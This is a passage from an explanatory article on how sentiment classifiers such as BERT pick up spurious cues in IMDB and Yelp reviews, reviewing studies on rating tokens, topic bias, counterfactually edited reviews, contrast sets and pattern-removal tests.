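| Names, mostly positive | "james stewart", "walter matthau" | 85 | 666 |
| Running times | "30 minutes", "2 hours" | 1,083 | 329 |

The grammar learned from reviewers' usage to put nearly all the ratings into one category, including letter grades ("my grade: d") and stars. The category also contains "highly recommended", which is not a rating.

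The figures for names need more caution. Friedman and colleagues chose the names for their association with a class and then counted them in the same reviews, so the groups would look somewhat one-sided even if part of the association were due to chance. One badly received film can also make all its actors' names look negative, and such associations may not hold in the test set, which contains other films.

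Running times are not clearly spurious. "30 minutes" expresses no opinion by itself, but a reviewer who mentions it may mean that they stopped watching after half an hour. In that case, the surrounding words express the sentiment, and the running time is part of a common complaint.

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) start their audit from a trained model instead of the labels. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, reaching 93% accuracy, and took 2,500 test reviews that the model had classified as negative. They measured each token's importance by gradient length, the attribution method that did best overall on planted cues in BERT. They then kept each review's five most important tokens and grouped reviews with similar scores.

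When the reviews were split into five groups, four had leading tokens such as "terrible", "awful" and "worst". The leading tokens of the fifth group, which contained 5% of the reviews, were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

To check what this group contained, Ebert and colleagues wrote search patterns for phrases such as "3 out of 10" and "gives it a 4", which matched 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The next table compares the grouping by importance with two alternatives. One represents each review by the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between its tokens and the predicted class, and the other by the vector from which BERT makes its prediction. For each method, the table describes the group with the highest precision, which is the share of its reviews that contain a rating. Recall is the share of the 245 reviews that the group contains.

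| Basis for grouping | Precision, 5 groups | Recall, 5 groups | Precision, 20 groups | Recall, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token importance in BERT | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| PMI with the predicted class | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| BERT's final vector | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

A random group would have a precision of about 0.10, so PMI hardly helps. The token "3" occurs in reviews of both classes, so it has a low PMI even though "3/10" is almost always negative. Any measure that counts single tokens has this weakness, including α and the posterior difference.

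The result also depends on the attribution method. With integrated gradients instead of gradient length, the best group had a precision of only 0.13 and a recall of 0.16, so someone using only that method would have missed the ratings.

About half of the reviews with ratings in their text were not in the group. Most of these had no more than one digit among their five most important tokens, so BERT's predictions for them were apparently more sensitive to other words.

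At least 12% of all IMDB reviews contain a rating, based on the same search patterns, and these reviews are spread evenly over both classes and over the training and test sets. That is far more than the roughly 900 training reviews in Friedman and colleagues' two rating groups, partly because those groups include only the highest-ranking phrases. The ratings probably have little effect on overall accuracy. If BERT classified every review with a rating correctly, it would have to classify 92% of the others correctly to reach 93% overall. Assuming the reviews with ratings would otherwise be no harder than the rest, the ratings would then add about one percentage point.

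### Topics in Yelp reviews

A sentiment classifier could also associate a whole topic with a class. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined this on Yelp, IMDB and other corpora. They asked ChatGPT which topics the reviews discuss and chose frequent ones that should not affect the sentiment. For Yelp these were food, service and price.

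ChatGPT then marked which reviews mention each topic. Its labels for service matched human annotations 90.4% of the time on a set of restaurant reviews that already had them. Most Yelp reviews that mention food or price are positive, while most that mention service are negative.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and measured its bias for each topic:

bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with the topic − accuracy on positive reviews without it) − (accuracy on negative reviews with the topic − accuracy on negative reviews without it)

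Results are in percentage points, and a positive value suggests that the topic shifts predictions towards the positive class. The researchers then repeated the training on two other versions of the data. In the filtered version, every review that mentions the topic belongs to the topic's more common class. In the masked version, a neutral marker replaces the ten words most closely associated with the topic.

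| Topic | More common class | Original reviews | Filtered | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: food | positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.02 |
| Yelp: service | negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.02 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | not tested |
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 4.75 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.08 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 8.28 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use the associations between topics and labels. The filtered versions support this, since the bias for service became negative when all the training reviews about service were negative. The results for the original reviews are less convincing. The model's bias for service was positive, although service is mostly negative in the corpus, and its bias for price was close to zero, although price is mostly positive.

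Some of these values may be due to chance. If the 4,000 Yelp test reviews were split evenly among the four groups in the formula, random variation would typically move the bias by about 1.4 points. Uneven groups would make this variation larger.

The bias can also arise without any association in the training data. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few example reviews in which the labels were balanced for each topic, and it still had a bias of 2.97 for food on Yelp and 6.40 for music on IMDB. GPT-3.5 may have learned these biases from other texts, or positive reviews about food may be easier to classify than other positive reviews because they contain more words like "delicious".

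Masking ten words usually reduced the bias but did not remove it, and for acting it increased. If the remaining bias comes from the topic, it doesn't depend on just a few words, and a list of spurious words would not be enough to find it.

Other work on Yelp studies associations that researchers created. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) uses a version of the Yelp data in which low-rated reviews are rewritten in Hemingway's style and high-rated ones in Shakespeare's. Researchers can use such data to test a method for making models more robust, but it doesn't show which spurious cues occur in real Yelp reviews.

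### From an association to a model's decision

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which exists in the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The results for the word "service" on Yelp illustrate the difference.

The audits provide different amounts of evidence about models. Friedman and colleagues' counts for IMDB involve no classifier. They did test whether models use the patterns they found, but only on two other datasets, which contain pairs of sentences and pairs of questions. Wang and Culotta's weights show directly what their logistic regression uses, but a model that uses context might treat the same words differently. The short sentences may also have increased the weight of names like "spielberg", because they contain few other words that could account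 for the label. Ebert and colleagues' gradients show which tokens BERT is sensitive to, but not what it would predict if the rating were different.

Gardner and colleagues gave trained models a single word as the whole input. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each class with the 50 that had the lowest. The model gave the class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first set. On a much smaller dataset for a similar task, the difference was about 2 points. The models had clearly learned to associate single words with classes, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are so unusual that the result may not carry over to full texts.

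Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic search found no irrelevant patterns in IMDB that classifiers depended on. This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence about ratings, because ratings are strongly relevant to sentiment and a search for irrelevant patterns could reasonably exclude them.

A model that relies on ratings should misclassify reviews whose label contradicts the rating in the text, such as positive reviews that contain "3/10". Only 18 of about 900 reviews in Friedman and colleagues' rating groups have such a contradiction, and some of these may quote another person's score or refer to another film. That is too few to separate the effect of the rating from that of the other words, so researchers have to create more by editing reviews.

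## What happens when the words in a review are changed

Researchers test a classifier with counterfactual edits, which either reverse a review's sentiment while keeping most of its words or remove particular words while keeping the sentiment. Another approach leaves the text of the reviews unchanged and changes which reviews the model trains on or how they are labeled.

### Reviews rewritten to reverse their sentiment

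Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 IMDB reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two people edited each review, and the researchers randomly chose one of the acceptable versions. Neither version was acceptable for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, 488 of them for testing.

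Some editors replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing". Others put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)", or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Two editors of the same review often changed different places. Of the places that at least one of them changed, both changed 42% in reviews of up to 50 tokens, but only 16% in reviews of more than 300. A long review expresses its sentiment in many places, so no single smallest set of words decides it.

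Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews. One was a support vector machine, a linear bag-of-words classifier much like logistic regression. It classified 80.0% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51.0% of the edited ones, which is no better than guessing. A bidirectional LSTM fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, and BERT from 87.4% to 82.2%.

One explanation is that the models had learned spurious cues, such as a film's genre, which the editors left in place. To check for such cues in the unedited text, the researchers cut the edited passages out of the training reviews and trained the models on the rest. Three of the five models still classified 58% to 60% of the original test reviews correctly. With 488 test reviews, chance typically shifts a result by only about two points, so the remaining words carried some information about the label. BERT learned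 nothing useful from them and scored 49.2%.

Not all of the unedited words are spurious cues, though. "Deep" and "realistic" are praise in most reviews, and a bag-of-words model still counts them as praise when they appear in mocking quotation marks. It also fails to recognize "supposed to be fantastic" as a complaint. A model that fails on the edited reviews gives too much weight to the words that stayed the same, but those words may be genuine cues whose context the model can't use.

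More training data helped some models and not others. With 19,000 original reviews, the support vector machine's accuracy on the edited reviews rose to 60.9%, while naive Bayes fell to 42.8%, clearly worse than guessing. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own counts, so it never discounts a word like "matinee" in the earlier six-review example, even when other words already account for its association with sentiment. A support vector machine can discount such words, which may explain why the two models moved in opposite directions, although they also differ in other ways.

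### What training on both versions changes

When a training set contains both the original and edited versions of each review, every review is paired with one that has the opposite label. Suppose a word occurs c₊ times in the positive originals and c₋ times in the negative ones, and editors never add or remove it. Both reviews in each pair then contain the word the same number of times, so it occurs c₊ + c₋ times in each class of the combined corpus. Its signed count, average signed frequency α and posterior difference are therefore all zero.

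The original counts cancel for edited words too. What remains is

signed count in the combined corpus = A − B

where A is the number of times editors added the word when making reviews positive, minus the number of times they deleted it, and B is the same quantity for reviews they made negative. According to the theory of the first gradient step, the first thing a model learns from such a corpus therefore comes entirely from the editors' choices.

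This explains one of the clearest results of the experiment. Linear models trained on either version alone gave large weights to words such as "romantic", "horror", "script" and "minutes". Editors had no reason to change these words, so the words stopped predicting sentiment when the researchers combined the two versions. It is debatable whether "minutes" is spurious, as with the running times discussed earlier.

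Genuine cues can disappear in the same way. If editors always made "superb" sarcastic instead of deleting it, its signed count would also be zero. According to Ravuru and Srivastava's summary, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that the benefit of counterfactually augmented data depends on which edits people make. One possible reason is that some edits make genuine cues disappear in this way.

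The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 3,400 reviews drawn from both the original and edited versions. It gives percent accuracy on the original and edited IMDB test reviews and on Yelp reviews. ELMo is an older pretrained language model, combined here with an LSTM.

| Model | IMDB original: trained on originals | IMDB original: trained on both | IMDB edited: trained on originals | IMDB edited: trained on both | Yelp: trained on originals | Yelp: trained on both |
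|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.1 | 83.7 | 54.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 | 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 86.1 | 48.2 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 89.6 |
| ELMo with LSTM | 82.4 | 85.0 | 61.1 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 80.4 | 81.5 | 59.6 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 95.1 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The large gains on edited reviews are weak evidence of better understanding, because the same pool of editors revised both the training and test reviews. A support vector machine trained only on edited reviews classified 91.2% of the edited test reviews correctly, so counting words is enough to recognise the editors' additions. When making reviews positive, the editors most often inserted words such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". BERT could also tell original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time.

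The Yelp results are more convincing because no one had edited those reviews. Training on both versions improved all five models by 4 to 12 points. It also gave better results in nine of the ten comparisons on Amazon reviews and Twitter messages. Film-specific words lose their weight in the combined corpus, and the words editors insert are common in reviews of any product, so both effects should help a model on restaurant reviews.

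### Doubts about edited training data

Editing reviews may not be a better use of people's time than collecting more of them. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples improved accuracy on other datasets, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. Edited examples sometimes made models less robust to deliberately difficult cases.

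That result doesn't directly apply to sentiment, where Kaushik and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that edited data worked better. But their comparison used only 3,400 reviews, and ordinary IMDB reviews are plentiful. In a later experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava, a BERT model trained on ordinary IMDB reviews classified 91.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 89.4% for the BERT model trained on both original and edited reviews. This comparison is rough because the two Yelp test sets may differ, but it suggests that a large set of ordinary reviews can work as well as a small set of edited ones.

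The instruction to change as little as possible may also limit the benefit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews with larger changes and more varied wording. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of review and other kinds, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. Larger rewrites introduce more new sentiment words, so A − B differs from zero for more of the vocabulary.

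### Contrast sets

Edited reviews are also useful purely as a test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small changes to its test examples, usually changes that reverse the label. They call the results contrast sets, and they produced 488 edited reviews for IMDB. One negative review was made positive by changing "The premise is promising, gags are copious" to "The premise is perfect, gags are hilarious" and making several other edits.

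A BERT model trained on original reviews classified 93.8% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 84.2% of the edited ones. People did about equally well on both, scoring 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones in a sample of at least 100 pairs.

BERT was right about both versions of a review in 77.8% of pairs. If all three of its percentages refer to the same reviews, it almost never got both versions wrong, so it must have given both versions the same label in about 22% of pairs. In those pairs, the edit affected the prediction too little to change the label.

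Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it has learned the task, because nobody can test every possible change to a review. A sentiment model could also classify an edited review correctly just by adding up word weights, especially when the editor inserted strong words. For example, a bag-of-words model could handle the change from "promising" to "perfect" and from "copious" to "hilarious" if its weights for the new words were large enough.

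### Test reviews without the strongest training phrases

In *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018) left the reviews unchanged and split them so that the most class-associated phrases in the training set never occur in the test set. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train naive Bayes on all 50,000 IMDB reviews, using phrases of one to five words, and select up to 1,500 of the highest-weighted phrases for each class.
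2. Link each selected phrase to every review that contains it.
3. Put the largest group of connected reviews into the training set and all other reviews into the test set.
4. If the test set is too small, repeat the process with fewer phrases.

The phrases came from the classifier, not from a published list of sentiment words, so some may be spurious cues. Most of the vocabulary still occurred in both sets. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

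| Model | Random split | Split by phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Logistic regression | 90.5 | 80.6 |
| LSTM | 90.6 | 81.9 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 91.4 | 83.1 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with adaptive word dropout | 91.2 | 86.0 |

The error rate of most models roughly doubled. Sachan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers depend on key phrases and do little to combine the meanings of words. The drop may overstate this dependence, because a review that contains none of the selected phrases has no links and so goes into the test set. The test set may therefore contain unusually many reviews with mild or indirect opinions, which would be harder for any classifier.

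Logistic regression still classified four in five test reviews correctly, even though it can learn nothing about a phrase that is missing from its training set. Weaker cues must therefore carry most of the same information. The LSTMs had some extra help because their word vectors came from the combined text of both sets, so a strong word that appeared only in the test set could start out close to similar words from the training set.

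Adaptive word dropout hides words at random during training, and hides a word more often if its embedding has been receiving large gradients, so the model has to learn from the rest of the review. The method raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the phrase-based split and lowered it by only 0.2 points on the random split. The ordinary LSTM had evidently relied more on a few strong phrases than it needed to.

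### Adjectives that decide the label

In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) instead strengthened an association by selecting about 6,000 IMDB reviews that contain adjectives from either a positive list ("good", "great", "wonderful", "excellent", "best") or a negative list ("bad", "terrible", "awful", "poor", "negative"), but not both. The adjectives alone indicated the correct label for 67% of these reviews, which is well above chance but far below the accuracy of a full bag-of-words model.

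Bansal and colleagues then changed the labels of none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the remaining reviews to match their adjectives. They fine-tuned a DistilBERT model on each version and tested it on reviews where this artificial association did not hold. Accuracy fell as the association grew stronger.

Changing labels instead of words makes the results harder to interpret. A hostile review that contains "good" once now has a positive label, so up to a third of the labels are wrong, and wrong labels alone can reduce accuracy. However, the model probably learned a simpler rule and did not just memorise wrong labels, because the activations of individual neurons varied less from review to review as the adjectives became more reliable. When the researchers shuffled labels at random in a different experiment, the activations varied more.

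These adjectives do indicate sentiment, but the experiment shows that a pretrained model will give even a genuine cue too much weight if doing so helps it predict the training labels.

### Removing sentiment words and keeping the sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava asked whether a model trained on ordinary reviews depends on particular sentiment words. In the first step of their automatic procedure, UNMASK, the language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts without labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. Each pattern is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a class in two separate parts of the data.

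On IMDB, all ten patterns selected this way were lists of sentiment words. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a review belongs to the class if it matches the pattern, divided by the odds if it does not. It is calculated from counts of reviews, unlike the odds ratio defined earlier, which uses counts of tokens.

| Words in the pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Matching reviews that belong to the class | Reviews in the class that match |
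|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad", "worst", "terrible" | negative | 4.88 | 75% | 49% |
| "stupid", "crap", "sucks", "terrible" | negative | 6.67 | 84% | 23% |
| "superb", "excellent", "wonderful" | positive | 5.26 | 82% | 18% |
| "amazing", "astonishing", "astonished" | positive | 5.25 | 83% | 7% |

The mean odds ratio of the ten patterns was 5.14. Some of the code does not work as described. One pattern is supposed to find "favorite" near a negation, but it accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, including inside "know", so in practice it finds "favorite" with or without a negation.

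To test whether BERT depends on a pattern, GPT-4o edits texts that match it so that they no longer match but keep their label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the edited text without seeing the original label, and the edit counts only if the two labels agree. The measured effect is

Δp = probability of the pattern's class after the edit − probability before it

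A pattern counts as exploited if Δp is below −3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

Eight of the ten IMDB patterns matched enough reviews to be tested. BERT exploited none of them, and the average shift was 0.67 points. It also exploited none of the five SST-2 patterns, where the average shift was 0.26 points. But when the same procedure removed word overlap between two sentences in an inference task, the probability fell by 11 to 15 points.

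Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to make BERT less dependent on the eight patterns. One method retrained only the last layer, on reviews chosen so that matching a pattern did not help predict the class. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 91.85%. Seven of eight methods stayed within half a percentage point of the original accuracy.

The eighth method, LEACE, removes the directions in the model's vectors that indicate whether a text matches a pattern. It reduced accuracy to 72.22%. This shows that BERT's internal vectors don't cleanly separate the presence of "terrible" from the prediction that a review is negative. It doesn't prove that BERT needs the words in the pattern, because the same directions also carry the whole review's sentiment.

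### Why a small shift does not mean that BERT ignores the words

Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the null result in two ways. The first is reasonable: sentiment words are associated with a class because they express what the task measures. The second is that these are associations which "models have learned to ignore". The experiment does not support this, because a model that gives weight to many sentiment words would produce the same result.

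Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and "terrible" has a weight of 1.4 towards the negative class, which multiplies the odds of a negative label by about four. The table shows how deleting the word without replacing it changes the probability of a negative label. Here f is the model's total score for the negative class before the deletion.

| f before | Probability before | Probability after | Shift in points |
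|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 33.2% | −33.6 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 64.6% | −23.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.1% | −5.1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.0% | −0.7 |

The word has the same weight in every row. In the last row, removing it causes a shift about as large as the average on IMDB, so someone using the test would conclude that the model doesn't exploit the word. A fine-tuned model is often as confident as in that row, because long reviews usually contain many sentiment words that agree.

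The edits must also preserve the sentiment, so they do more than delete words. The published instructions, written for the inference task, forbid replacing a word with a close synonym. If the same rule applied to reviews, the rest of the text or a rephrased passage had to convey the sentiment. Either way, the edited review still contains evidence for the same class, and the model may give that evidence as much weight as it gave the original words.

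The label check makes large shifts even less likely because it tends to exclude the reviews in which the word mattered most. If "terrible" was the only clear sign of a negative opinion, Qwen3-32B might no longer label the review negative after the word is removed, and the edit would not count.

This explanation fits IMDB better than SST-2. SST-2 sentences are short and rarely contain many other sentiment words, so the rephrased passage must usually have supplied the missing evidence. The SST-2 result is also based on few texts, since even the most common pattern would match only about 80 sentences of its own class in the sample of 5,000.

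However, an earlier step in the procedure gives some evidence that BERT does use the words in these patterns. According to the paper's appendix, the eight IMDB patterns had already passed a screening test on unedited reviews. A pattern passes if BERT predicts its class unusually often for reviews that match the pattern but belong to the opposite class. BERT was therefore more likely to mistake a negative review for a positive one if it contained words like "superb". This doesn't prove that the words caused the errors, because reviews that mix praise and complaint are harder to classify anyway.

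Removing genuine cues can also shift predictions in a different task, toxicity classification. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of a toxic label by 67 points. Insults are genuine cues for toxicity, just as "terrible" is for a negative review. Whether a word is a genuine cue therefore doesn't determine the outcome of the test, which more likely depends on how much other evidence the edited text contains.

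The sentiment experiment used one architecture, BERT, and one random start. Ravuru and Srivastava do not report how many edited reviews they used for each pattern, or any human check of those edits. For the other two tasks, a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept their label.

### Which question each kind of edit answers

The null result rules out the possibility that BERT decides mainly by looking for a short list of words such as "bad" and "worst". If it did, removing those words would change its predictions even when the review still expressed the same opinion. The next table shows what such a classifier and two others would do under the two kinds of edit.

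| How the classifier decides | Remove listed words, keep the sentiment | Reverse the sentiment, keep most words |
|---|---|---|
| by a short list of words | prediction often changes | often wrong if those words stay |
| by adding up the weights of many words | prediction hardly changes | often wrong, since most words favour the old class |
| by the sentiment of the whole text | prediction hardly changes | usually right |

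Changing a review's words while preserving its sentiment can reveal whether a classifier uses a short list of words, but not whether it adds up evidence from many words or follows the sentiment of the whole text. Edits that reverse the sentiment can separate those last two possibilities, provided that the editor doesn't just insert stronger words.

On the reviews edited to reverse sentiment, the linear support vector machine was 51% to 61% accurate, depending on how many original reviews it had trained on. Low accuracy is expected from a model that adds up word weights. BERT did much better, classifying 88.3% of the crowd workers' edited reviews correctly after training on 19,000 original reviews, and the BERT model tested on the contrast set reached 84.2%. BERT usually classifies a review correctly after its sentiment is reversed, but the unchanged words still mislead it more often than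 they mislead people.

Edits that preserve sentiment are better suited to testing for spurious cues. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name removes the cue without rewording the opinion. Such edits can reveal strong dependence. When Eshuijs and colleagues inserted actors' names into excerpts, GPT-2's accuracy collapsed. Ratings are harder to test. The crowd workers who changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" also changed the opinion around it, so their edits can't isolate the effect of the number. Changing only the number would isolate its effect but make the review contradict itself.

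To find out how much weight BERT gives to "terrible", one could replace it with a neutral word in reviews that the model rates about equally likely to be positive or negative, and measure the change in f rather than in probability. Using a rephrased complaint instead of the neutral word would then show how much of that change the rephrasing reverses.
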